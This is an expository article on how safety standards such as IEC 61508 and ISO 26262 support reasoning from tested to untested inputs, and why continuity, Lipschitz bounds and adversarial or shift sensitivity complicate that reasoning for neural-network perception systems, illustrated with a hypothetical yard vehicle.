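# Verifying learned perception systems on untested inputs

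## What has to be verified, and why only a sample of inputs can be tested

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about the surroundings, for example that a pedestrian is eight metres ahead. In a learned perception system, a trained model, usually a neural network, does this. Cars with automatic emergency braking and many mobile robots use such systems. If a wrong statement could injure someone, engineers have to verify the system before the machine goes into use. They can test only a small part of the inputs it will receive, so every approval relies on inferring from those tests how the system will behave on other inputs. To judge that inference, one needs to know what safety engineering requires of a machine and what a neural network is.

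### Functional safety and hazard analysis

Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a light barrier that cuts the power to a press when a hand crosses it adds to functional safety, whereas a fence around the press adds only to safety in general.

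Functional safety took shape around a dispute over software, which raised much the same doubts that neural networks raise now. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) recounts that plants ran their safety logic on electromechanical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, and that many engineers doubted software belonged there. They found it less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, and they feared faults that could stay hidden for years until a rare operating condition triggered them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) responded in 1998 with the first edition of IEC 61508, which remains the general standard.

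Work under the standard starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a machine can cause harm. The IEC (2005) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade behind a safety cover. Anyone who opens the cover while the blade turns may lose a finger. The developer uses this hazard to define a safety function (the blade must not run while the cover is open) and then a requirement for how dependably that function must work. Such protective functions come second in the usual order of preference. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats this order, in which developers first design the danger out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to users.

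### Integrity levels

The dependability requirement is a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade that sets how strictly developers must build a safety function and how rarely it may fail. For functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year, the SIL limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves people without the function's protection, so stopping the machine unnecessarily does not count. Lundteigen and Rausand give the ranges below in *Concepts and Requirements*. The last column converts each upper limit into years of continuous running.

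| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | in about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | in about 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | in about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | in about 11,400 years |

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010) does not allow anyone to claim a rate below 10^-9 for a single system. It justifies this floor as the best that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

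In practice, engineers calculate the rates in the table for random hardware failures, although the table appears to limit failures of every kind. Contacts wear out and memory cells fail, and records from many identical parts show how often. Software does not wear out. Each software failure results from a mistake in specification, design or use, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and the ILO Encyclopaedia lists "some particular combination of inputs" among its triggers. According to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, which reproduces the IEC's explanatory text, a numerical demonstration is generally possible only for random hardware failures, and assessors have to judge software qualitatively. "SIL 2 software" is shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suited to a particular safety function at SIL 2.

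Developers choose those techniques from checklists. Lundteigen and Rausand mention semi-formal specification methods, modular design, restricted programming languages, and static and dynamic testing, among others. A developer who meets all the requirements may then claim the target failure rate for the function, although the IEC concedes in the same sentence that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The claim rests on industrial experience that such methods leave few enough faults. That experience comes from programs that people wrote, and how much of it applies to a trained network is an open question.

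Carmakers use a related scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scheme. Analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability by the driver (C1 to C3), then look up the level in a table. The level depends only on the sum of the three digits: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with lower sums get no ASIL and fall under ordinary quality management.

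These grades concern malfunctions, but a camera system can overlook a person even when every component works. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analysed a hands-off driving feature twice. In their malfunction analysis, they put unintended activation under ordinary quality management because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their second analysis, they examined what happens when working perception software misjudges the road. They found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, which was serious enough to require further assessment of the remaining risk. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this second kind of hazard.

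A learned perception system can therefore fall under several documents at once:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems.
- ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles.
- ISO 21448 deals with road-vehicle functions that work as built but prove inadequate for a situation, and with foreseeable misuse.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles.
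- ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses AI in safety functions across industries.
- ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 gives guidance on testing AI-based systems.
- ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks.

### A yard vehicle and its target

In this hypothetical example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, an automated vehicle moves trailers around a freight yard where people also walk. The hazard is that it hits someone. The operator cannot keep people out altogether, so the vehicle has a safety function that stops it when a person is within 20 m. A neural network detects people in camera images and estimates their positions, and a few lines of ordinary code trigger the brakes if any position is within the limit. The vehicle encounters ten people an hour. The risk assessment requires SIL 2, so the function must fail dangerously fewer than 10^-6 times an hour.

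A dangerous failure here is an encounter in which a person stands within 20 m and no stop command follows in time. At 10 encounters an hour, a system that misses a fraction p of them fails 10 × p times an hour on average. Keeping this rate below 10^-6 requires p below 10^-7, or fewer than one miss in ten million encounters. At that limit, one vehicle working 4,000 hours a year would miss one encounter every 250 years on average, and a thousand such vehicles would together miss four a year.

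The example simplifies in two ways. First, a SIL applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, as Omron points out, so the camera, computer and brakes ought to share the 10^-6 limit. The example allots all of it to the perception system, whereas a real one would get only a part and would have to fail less often. Second, the example puts a number on a network's misses, which are systematic failures that the standard leaves to qualitative judgement. The number is still meaningful because, although the same network gives the same answer to the same image, the people it encounters and the light they appear in vary by chance, so misses occur with some frequency in use. How many test hours it takes to establish that frequency is a separate statistical question.

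The target applies to whole encounters. An encounter spans many camera frames, and one missed frame does no harm if the next one triggers the brakes. Suppose the network misses one frame in a hundred and an accident requires four successive misses. Independent misses would give a failure probability of 10^-8, comfortably inside the target, but the real probability would be higher because successive frames look almost alike, and whatever hid the person in the first will often hide them in the fourth.

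A figure of this sort is meaningless without the conditions under which it holds. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the places, weather, light and traffic in which the system is meant to work. For the yard vehicle it might read "this yard, paved surfaces, up to 15 km/h, daylight or floodlighting, no snow or dense fog, people on foot". The hands-off feature that Abbaspour and colleagues studied is meant for divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. The perception software itself helps to decide whether the car is inside that domain, so a false "yes" could lead the driver to let go of the wheel outside it. The Bureau of Indian Standards report explains that developers can define the boundary either as a set of input data or as a profile of real-world use. The second is far easier for a camera, since nobody can list the pixel arrays that count as dense fog.

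### A function that nobody wrote

To a computer an image is an array of numbers. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds 6,220,800 of them, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. A neural network is a function f that takes such an array x and returns a label ("person") or a list of positions. It computes in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple nonlinear step, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero:

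h = max(0, Wx + b)

The result h becomes the input of the next layer. The entries of W and b are the weights, and they alone determine what the finished network does. Most networks for images are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* that leading networks already had up to hundreds of millions of weights.

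Training sets the weights. Engineers collect images x₁ to x_N, and people attach the correct answer y to each. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output lies from that answer, and a training program looks for weights w that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

The training program starts with random weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss L, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times, usually on small batches of images. In the yard vehicle, at least, the developers then freeze the weights.

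A network can reach a low loss by fitting peculiarities of its training images, which is called overfitting. Engineers therefore keep a test set of images out of training and measure performance on it. They usually hold back another set, the "validation set", to decide when to stop training. "Validation" has a different meaning in safety engineering, as the Bureau of Indian Standards report warns. There, verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether the system built to those requirements suits its actual use. Verifying the yard vehicle means showing that it misses no more than one encounter in ten million. Validating it includes checking whether 20 m is enough to stop a loaded vehicle on wet asphalt.

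Ordinary software is easier to verify. If the vehicle must stop when a reported distance falls below 20 m, a programmer writes a line of code for that requirement, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. The network has no such line for recognising a person, because nobody knows how to define a person in pixel values, which is why the developers used training. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the choice of training data and loss function takes the place of the specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. Developers also cannot repair one behaviour in isolation. If they add images of crouching workers, training shifts weights throughout the network, and detection of people in rain may get better or worse.

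Coverage testing also works poorly for image networks. Testers of ordinary code measure which lines and branches their tests have executed, because an unexecuted branch points to a case they forgot. A typical image network performs the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph can execute practically all of its code. Borg and colleagues concluded that the source-code reviews and coverage tests of ISO 26262 do not apply to such networks. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a working group of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology similarly described a gap between AI components and conventional good practice, which developers must close with other safety arguments.

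### Counting the inputs

Testing every possible image is infeasible. The yard vehicle's camera can produce 256 to the power 6,220,800 different images, a number with nearly 15 million digits. Even a thumbnail of 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, allows 2^400 images, or about 10^120. A computer that had checked a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 4 × 10^26.

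Almost all of these pictures are static that no camera in a yard will ever record, so we can count scenes instead. With 40 distances, 60 directions, 20 postures, 100 outfits, 50 states of lighting, 10 kinds of weather, 1,000 backgrounds and 20 ways for a trailer to hide part of the person, there are 4.8 × 10^13 combinations. These figures are invented and rather coarse. Staging one combination a second would take about a million and a half years. A simulator that renders a thousand a second would need about 1,500 years, and a thousand such simulators would need about a year and a half, so somebody with enough money could finish this list.

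Testing every combination would still not test every input, because each combination covers an enormous number of different images. If every value in a single photograph can stay as it is or move up or down by one step out of 256, a change too small for anyone to see, the number of possible images has almost three million digits. Simulated pictures also differ from what the real camera records. Each test also needs a test oracle, a source of the correct answer for judging the result, and the Bureau of Indian Standards report calls it infeasible to prepare oracles for all outcomes within a development project.

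Conventional software can also have too many possible inputs to test them all. A routine that adds two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. No one attempts this, because the programmer can see that the same few instructions handle every pair. Safety engineers rely on such uniformity when they sort inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups they assume the software handles alike, and test one input from each group.

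## How safety standards reason from tested cases to untested ones

IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart ISO 26262 recommend three main ways of choosing software tests. Testers sort inputs into equivalence classes, try values at the borders between the classes, and measure how much of the code their tests execute. Each method keeps the number of tests manageable but relies on an assumption about the untested inputs.

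How strongly a standard recommends a method depends on the integrity level. The IEC (1997) gave the grades below in a draft of Part 3. R means "recommended" and HR means "highly recommended". A developer who omits a highly recommended method must justify the omission and get the assessor's agreement.

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence classes, tests of the whole software | R | HR | HR | HR |
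| Equivalence classes, tests of subsystems | R | R | R | HR |
| Boundary values | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Structural coverage | R | R | HR | HR |

ISO 26262 similarly grades each software technique "++", "+" or "o" for every ASIL. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 of these techniques in Part 6 of the standard, 34 of them for single units of code.

### Equivalence classes

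Part 7 of IEC 61508, a catalogue of techniques, describes testing by equivalence classes as a way to test software adequately with as little test data as possible, with at least one test per class (IEC, 2000). Classes can be based on the specification, grouping inputs that the program should treat the same way or that should lead to the same result. They can also be based on the code, grouping inputs that send the program down the same path.

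The yard vehicle's braking code must stop the vehicle at distances below 20 m, so a tester could define three classes: distances from 0 to just under 20 m, distances of 20 m or more, and invalid values such as −1, which should also stop the vehicle. Tests at 10 m, 50 m and −1 then satisfy the method. If the code commands a stop at 10 m, the tester infers that it would also do so at 3 m and 17.2 m.

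A test result for one input extends to the rest of its equivalence class if the class is homogeneous, meaning that the program either handles every input in it correctly or fails on every one. The term comes from Hamlet and Taylor's *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Running the test cannot establish homogeneity, since one result is compatible with any behaviour elsewhere in the class. *The Test Plan*, guidance from the certification company exida, openly describes equivalence classes as reducing the number of test cases "by asserting" something about a subset of the inputs.

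### Boundary values

Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, for example by writing "less than or equal to" where the specification requires "less than". In boundary-value analysis, testers therefore choose inputs at and around each edge to check that the program changes its behaviour where the specification requires. The IEC also advises them to look for inputs that drive the output to its limits, and to take special care with zero, which can cause a division by zero or represent an empty list.

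For the braking code, suitable tests are 19.9 m, 20.0 m and 20.1 m. If the vehicle stops only in the 19.9 m test, the tester concludes that the border is in the right place and that distances further from it give the same result as the nearest test. This assumes that the program has no other borders.

A program's behavior can change at a boundary that its specification doesn't mention. Hamlet and Taylor use a well-known exercise in which a program reads the lengths of three sides and prints the triangle's type. Suppose the programmer stores each length in eight bits, so values wrap around to zero after 255. The program correctly labels 5, 5, 5 as equilateral and 5, 5, 4 as isosceles. But given 300, 300, 44, it stores 44, 44, 44 and prints "equilateral". A tester who considers only the geometry has no reason to try a side longer than 255, but one who reads the code might notice the limit.

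### Structural coverage

The IEC lists several measures of structural coverage, of which statement coverage is the least rigorous. For the line "if the distance is below 20, stop", one test at 10 m executes the whole line and achieves full statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition is false, such as one at 50 m. When conditions are joined by "and" or "or", a stricter measure called MC/DC requires tests in which changing each condition alone changes the decision. The 2010 edition of the standard sets targets of 100 per cent for entry points, statements, branches and MC/DC, according to the tables reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

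Complete coverage shows that the tests executed every part of the code that the chosen measure counts. To conclude anything about other inputs, the tester has to assume that if a path works for one input, it works for every input that takes the same path. This assumption can fail even for a single line of code. Suppose the yard vehicle brakes at 1 m/s², so its stopping distance from v metres per second is v × v / 2 metres, but the programmer types v × 2 / 2 by mistake. A test at 2 m/s executes the line and returns 2 m, which is correct. At 4 m/s the vehicle needs 8 m, but the program returns 4 m.

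Three tests at different speeds would have exposed this mistake, provided the tester knew that the line computes a polynomial of degree at most two, because two such polynomials that agree at three points are identical. The tests and knowledge of the formula together justify the inference here.

### What the standards say about continuity

The IEC's descriptions of equivalence classes, boundary values and structural coverage refer to inputs that the program treats in the same way. They do not mention continuity or require similar inputs to give similar outputs. For simple numerical code, the two ideas are nearly the same. If the program applies one formula of sums and products throughout a class, its output changes gradually within the class, and any jumps occur at the borders, which boundary tests check. A tester who infers the result at 17.2 m from a test at 10 m assumes that nothing unexpected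 happens in between.

Other clauses make regular behaviour more likely. Under "structured programming", the IEC tells developers to keep the number of paths through a module small, to keep the relation between inputs and outputs as simple as possible, and to avoid basing branches on complex calculations. The stated aim is code that people can analyse without running it and that contains an absolute minimum of "statistically untestable behaviour". The 1997 draft highly recommends structured programming at every SIL. The standard therefore relies on regular behaviour without stating it as a condition, and recommends a coding style that tends to produce it.

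Guidance on AI comes closer to stating the condition. One of the four criteria for test data in the Bureau of Indian Standards report is whether results stay stable under the variations expected among inputs that a human analyst would group together. Testers who apply this criterion have to investigate whether a class is uniform instead of assuming it. The document is a technical report, however, so it imposes no requirements.

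An annex to the same report goes through the tables of IEC 61508 row by row and marks equivalence classes and boundary values as applicable to AI, without further comment. Salay and colleagues likewise judged that boundary-value analysis applies to machine learning without modification, because it treats the component as a black box, regardless of how the component was built. A tester can carry out the procedure on any component, but the results support conclusions about untested inputs only if the component behaves regularly between the tested ones. For hand-written code, the reason to expect this regularity is how programmers write the code.

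### From continuity to a usable distance

A function f is continuous at an input x if keeping the change in x small enough keeps the change in output as small as desired. Formally, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x′) is within ε of f(x) whenever x′ is within δ of x.

This definition guarantees that δ exists but puts no lower limit on its size, so a tester cannot use it to decide how far apart tests may be. For example, software that estimates the distance to a person could have zero error at every whole centimetre from 0 to 100 m, but an error that climbs steeply to 50 m and falls back to zero between 10.00 m and 10.01 m. The error is a continuous function of distance, yet 10,001 tests spaced a centimetre apart would all pass. For any finite set of tests, there is a continuous function that passes them all and fails badly in between.

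Continuity guarantees even less for digital inputs. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, point out that if an input consists of whole numbers, the only arbitrarily small change is no change at all. Every program with such inputs is therefore continuous. Pixel values are whole numbers, so every function of a digital image is continuous, even one that returns nonsense.

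The Lipschitz condition supplies the missing distance. It limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′| for all inputs x and x′

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant. Every function with a Lipschitz constant is continuous, but a continuous function may not have one. The exponential function, for instance, becomes steeper without limit as x grows, so no single L works for all x.

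With a known L, a tester can calculate how many tests are enough. Suppose the distance estimate may be wrong by at most 3 m anywhere between 0 and 100 m, and every test so far shows an error of at most 2 m. The tests then leave a margin of 1 m. Suppose also that the error changes by at most 0.5 m for each metre of distance, so L = 0.5. At a distance x from which the nearest test t is no more than 2 m away, the error can be at most

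2 + 0.5 × |x − t| ≤ 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 m

Each test covers 2 m on either side, or 4 m in all, so 25 tests at 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 98 m cover the whole range. In general, a range of length D with margin m needs D × L / (2m) tests, rounded up.

L has to come from knowledge of how the function works, because tests can give only a lower limit for it. A tester can divide the difference between two measured errors by the distance between the tests, but the error may vary faster somewhere in between. The spike near 10 m has a slope of 10,000, yet tests at whole centimetres would give a slope of zero. If the true constant in the example is 5 instead of 0.5, each test covers only 20 cm on either side and the tester needs 250 tests.

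Even with a reliable L, the number of tests grows quickly as inputs are added. Suppose ten inputs matter, such as distance, direction and brightness, each on a scale of 100 units, and the error changes by at most half the largest change in any input. The tester must then test every combination of 25 values per input, which is 25^10, or about 9.5 × 10^13, tests. At one test a second, they would take three million years.

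### The dispute over ordinary software

Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether hand-written software is regular enough for this kind of reasoning. In *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), Dick Hamlet argued that software, unlike most engineered products, does not behave continuously. An engineer can expect a beam that carries one tonne and three tonnes to carry two, but a program that handles inputs of 1 and 3 correctly may contain a separate instruction for 2. In the 1980s, David Parnas had similarly attributed the difficulty of building reliable software to the discontinuity of the functions that describe it.

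Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that branches are the main cause of jumps in a program's output, because a tiny change of input can make a condition false instead of true and send the program down another path. They add that a branch does not have to cause a jump. To prove that "if B then P1 else P2" is continuous, their method first proves that P1 and P2 are each continuous, then checks that they give the same result wherever a small change of input could change whether B is true.

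Two possible speed rules for the yard vehicle show the difference. Under the rule "0 km/h if the nearest person is closer than 20 m, otherwise 15 km/h", the permitted speed jumps by 15 km/h at 20 m. Under the rule "0 km/h if closer than 20 m, otherwise 1 km/h for every metre beyond 20 m, up to 15 km/h", both branches give 0 km/h at 20 m, so the rule is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 km/h per metre.

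Chaudhuri and colleagues show that several standard algorithms, including sorting, are also Lipschitz despite having many branches. If no number in a list changes by more than ε, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than ε either. For example, if the list (9, 8) changes to (8.4, 8.6), each number moves by 0.6 and their order reverses, but the sorted lists (8, 9) and (8.4, 8.6) differ by only 0.4 in each place. In route planning, if the length of every road in a network of N roads changes by at most ε, the length of the shortest route changes by at most N × ε, though the route itself may switch to entirely different roads.

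Some problems are inherently discontinuous. In the knapsack problem, a program chooses the most valuable set of items that fits a budget. If the budget is 10 and the only item costs 10 and is worth 100, the best total value is 100. If the item's price rises to 10.001, the best total value drops to zero. A correct program has to reproduce this jump, so a tester should not expect its output to be continuous across the whole range of inputs.

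The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous and claim only that many modules within them are. Their proofs also assume unlimited numerical precision, which real computers lack. The result supports proving regular behaviour one module at a time and reasoning from tests only in the modules where an engineer has proved it.

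*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the paper, goes further and offers an explanation for why testing works. It describes testing as assuming that a function which works for a sample of values also works for similar ones. A program could logically behave differently for every value, but the commentary argues that in practice programmers prefer abstractions that are easy to reason about and so "naturally strive toward continuity". This explanation is plausible and fits the IEC's advice on simple structure, but it is an observation about programmers' habits, unsupported by measurements. It also doesn't justify making the same assumption about functions produced by a training program.

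Hamlet and Taylor (1990) criticize the use of classes more directly. They imagine an ideal partition, in which two inputs belong to the same class only if the specification requires the same output for both and the program gives the same output for both. One test from each class would then show whether the program is correct. But to draw up these classes, the tester must already know whether the required and actual outputs differ in any of them. In the triangle program, 5, 5, 5 belongs to a class where both outputs are "equilateral", while 300, 300, 44 belongs to one where the specification requires "isosceles" and the program prints "equilateral". Finding out that the outputs differ in no class amounts to proving the program correct, which makes the tests unnecessary.

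The classes used in practice are cruder, and a large class may mix inputs that work with inputs that fail. Hamlet and Taylor note that after such a failure someone can always blame the definition of the class, since a finer division would have separated the two. But the tester does not know where to draw that division until the fault is found.

Duran and Ntafos found that partition testing, in which tests are chosen by class, was almost as valuable as the same number of random tests, even under assumptions that seemed to favour partition testing. Hamlet found random tests superior, by a margin that grew with the number of classes and the confidence required. Hamlet and Taylor later extended this analysis and concluded that partition testing as usually practised has little value for gaining confidence from successful tests.

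Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing as a source of confidence in a program, but they call it an essential part of software development because it helps find faults. A programmer who worries about a particular data structure can define a narrow class of inputs that stress it. If the worry is justified, a test from that class will probably fail and help locate the fault. Hamlet and Taylor especially value such tests against rare catastrophic failures, which random tests would seldom encounter. But once developers have fixed the faults these tests exposed, passing more of them gives little evidence of how often the program will fail in normal use. To learn that, testers need inputs that occur as often in the tests as they do in use.

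This weakens IEC 61508 less than it may seem to, because the standard combines a few tests per class with reviews, design rules and code analysis, and does not derive a failure rate from the tests. But an assessor who accepts a handful of successful class tests as evidence about all other inputs is relying mainly on those other activities.

### Bounding the error over all inputs

For some functions, engineers can replace the assumption with a proof. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) did so in *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software* for an alarm unit intended for nuclear power plants. The unit, whose software has about 12,000 lines of code, measures a quantity such as temperature or pressure, converts the reading and raises an alarm if the value passes a limit. They wanted to show that in a given configuration the conversion error never exceeded 1 per cent of the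 range.

They used the requirement that the conversion should be monotonic, meaning that the output never falls when the input rises. If a program is monotonic and gives the correct outputs 40 and 41 at two neighbouring test inputs, every output between those inputs must lie between 40 and 41. The correct value also lies in that range, because the specified function is monotonic too, so the program's error between the two inputs cannot exceed 1. This argument needs no Lipschitz constant for the program, because even if the output jumps, the jump cannot be larger than the difference between the two test results.

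The number of tests depends on the required accuracy r, expressed as a fraction of the full output range. If testers choose inputs whose correct outputs are evenly spaced, they need 1 + 1/r tests, or 101 for an accuracy of 1 per cent. If they space the inputs evenly instead, they need more tests if the function is steeper in some places than in others. For the same accuracy, they need 201 tests if the steepest slope is twice the average slope.

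Bishop and colleagues examined each step of the conversion separately to show that the program was monotonic. They used Frama-C, a tool for proving properties of C code, on the simpler functions. One function of over 1,000 lines was too complex to prove formally in full with the resources they had, so they proved some intermediate steps with the tool and the rest by hand. They proved entirely by hand that another function, which corrects for non-linear sensors, was monotonic. The analysis took 15 days, and running the automated tests took one. They estimated that a purely manual analysis would have taken two days but given less confidence.

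The conclusion covers every input in the chosen configuration. The conversion stays within 1 per cent, so the alarm works whenever the measured value exceeds the limit by more than 1 per cent of the input range. This guarantee depends on the proofs being correct. Parts of them were manual, and the formal proof relied on some basic mathematical statements that the tool had not verified, such as the rule that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a non-negative number preserves it. An assessor can examine each of these weak points more easily than a general belief that similar inputs behave alike.

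The method also works for several inputs, but it requires many more tests. If one input needs k tests, Bishop and colleagues estimate that n inputs need about (n × k)^n. For k = 25 and n = 10 this is about 9.5 × 10^23, ten billion times the earlier figure of 25^10, because their formula allows for errors from all ten inputs adding up. Knowing the function's structure can greatly reduce the number. If a proof shows that the program applies the same function to each input and adds the results, as when it averages successive readings, 25 tests are again enough. If a proof shows that a function of one input is linear, two tests, one at each end of the range, are enough.

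Monotonicity is useful for an alarm unit because a higher temperature should always produce a higher reading. Pixels in a camera image also range from dark to bright, but the distance to a person does not consistently increase or decrease as any one pixel gets brighter.

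## Whether that reasoning holds for a neural network

To reason from tested images to untested ones without a rule like monotonicity, a tester needs some other limit on how fast a network's output can change. The scores of common types of neural network change continuously, although engineers sometimes dismiss the idea by calling the networks discontinuous. But the scores often change too steeply for any usable limit, and the label jumps wherever one score overtakes another.

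### Scores, slopes and labels

A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. If we treat pixel values as real numbers, both steps are continuous, and so is any chain of such layers. The attention layers in newer image networks, which weigh parts of the picture against each other, are also continuous.

Over the limited range of brightness that a camera records, such a network also has a Lipschitz constant. Engineers can bound it layer by layer. Replacing negative values with zero never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the weights alone determine the factor by which a layer can enlarge it. Multiplying these factors gives a bound for all k layers:

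L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_k

This product is usually much too high, because it assumes that every layer enlarges the same difference as much as it can. For example, suppose the first layer of a tiny network computes max(0, 2x) and max(0, −2x), and the second layer adds the two. The output is 2|x|, so the true constant is 2. The bound is 4, because the first layer can double a difference and the second could double it again if both of its inputs rose together, which they never do. A chain of ten such networks has a true constant of 2^10, or 1,024, and a bound of 4^10, or just over a million.

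Suppose a classifier with these constants reports a person whenever its score is above zero, and gives one image a score of 8. The score cannot reach zero unless some pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at least 8/L. With the true constant, this minimum change is 0.0078, almost two of the camera's 256 brightness steps. With the bound, it is about one five-hundredth of a step, so the guarantee is correct but covers no change that the camera could record. Engineers can calculate tighter bounds around a single image, but each image needs its own proof.

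The last step picks the label with the highest score. If "person" scores 2.01 and "background" 2.00, a change of 0.02 in each score can reverse the label. The images at which the two highest scores tie form the decision boundary. Every classifier that uses more than one label has such a boundary, because one image can turn gradually into any other and the label must switch somewhere along the way. The output of a detector, which lists objects and their positions, changes just as abruptly when an object's confidence falls below the threshold for listing it.

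The output of the yard vehicle's braking code also jumps at 20 m, and a tester knows to try 19.9 m and 20.1 m. Nobody knows where a trained network's boundaries lie in a space of millions of pixel values, or how close they are to the images the camera will record.

### Covering an image with tests

Even a reliable and fairly small L would not make testing sufficient. The earlier example needed 25 tests for one input and 25^10 for ten. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a small icon, has 1,024 inputs. Under the same assumptions, the number of tests is

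25^1024 ≈ 10^1431

A smoother network would not make this feasible. If the error changed so slowly that two values per pixel were enough, the tester would still need 2^1024 tests, or about 10^308. If it changed more slowly still, the required number would drop directly to one, and testing a single uniform grey image would establish the system's behaviour on every image. No real perception system is that simple.

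A tester can still hope that networks behave regularly on the images that matter, even without a proof. Experiments can check this.

### How sharply outputs change in practice

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) began this line of research with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. For every network they studied, they found such changes that were too small for a person to notice. In their best-known examples, a network labelled slightly altered photographs of quite different things as "ostrich". The altered images often misled other networks too, including some trained on different data, so the cause was not specific to one network's weights.

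Part of the explanation may be that images have so many pixels. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) suggests that the weakness may come from nearly linear decision boundaries in spaces of many dimensions, and not simply from poor training. If a score adds up 1,024 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01, moving one pixel by one brightness step changes the score by 0.01. Moving every pixel one step in the direction that raises the score increases it by 10.24. If the pixels instead move up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.32. A tester who adds random noise to images could therefore run many tests without coming near the worst case.

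Nobody deliberately searches for bad inputs in a freight yard, so ordinary changes to the image matter more for the yard vehicle. A small sideways shift is one of the simplest, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) uses it to illustrate a requirement that engineers can state exactly. If g moves the content of an image I one pixel to the right, a pedestrian classifier F should satisfy F(g(I)) = F(I).

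Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that small shifts or changes of scale can drastically alter a network's prediction. They traced this to how networks shrink an image as it passes through their layers. For example, a layer that keeps every second value of the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 outputs 0, 9, 0. If the row shifts by one place to 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, the layer outputs 0, 0, 0 and the bright spot is lost. The sampling theorem from signal processing implies that the layer should smooth the row before discarding values, and the networks did not do this adequately.

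*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured the effect in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through attention. The experiment shifted photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite one. It compared an ordinary small network, a variant that adapts its sampling to the image, and the paper's own redesign. All figures are percentages of images.

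| | Ordinary | Adaptive sampling | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a shift | 70.4 | 68.4 | 70.5 |
| Same label after a random whole-pixel shift | 83.7 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Same label after a random half-pixel shift | 82.0 | 87.5 | 98.7 |
| Correct at the worst whole-pixel shift | 50.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Correct at the worst half-pixel shift | 52.9 | 62.9 | 69.5 |

The ordinary network changed its label for about one image in six, and more than a quarter of its correct answers became wrong at some whole-pixel shift. The variant with adaptive sampling was perfectly stable under whole-pixel shifts, but half-pixel shifts changed one label in eight. Someone who tested only whole-pixel shifts might therefore have concluded that shifts do not affect it. The redesigned network did much better without losing accuracy, so this weakness is not inevitable. The shifts were artificial, however,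 since a real camera movement brings new scenery in at the edge.

Another small change, the *one-pixel attack*, alters the value of a single pixel to mislead a network. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies of these attacks, but none measured whether vision transformers, a newer type of network, are protected by their patches.

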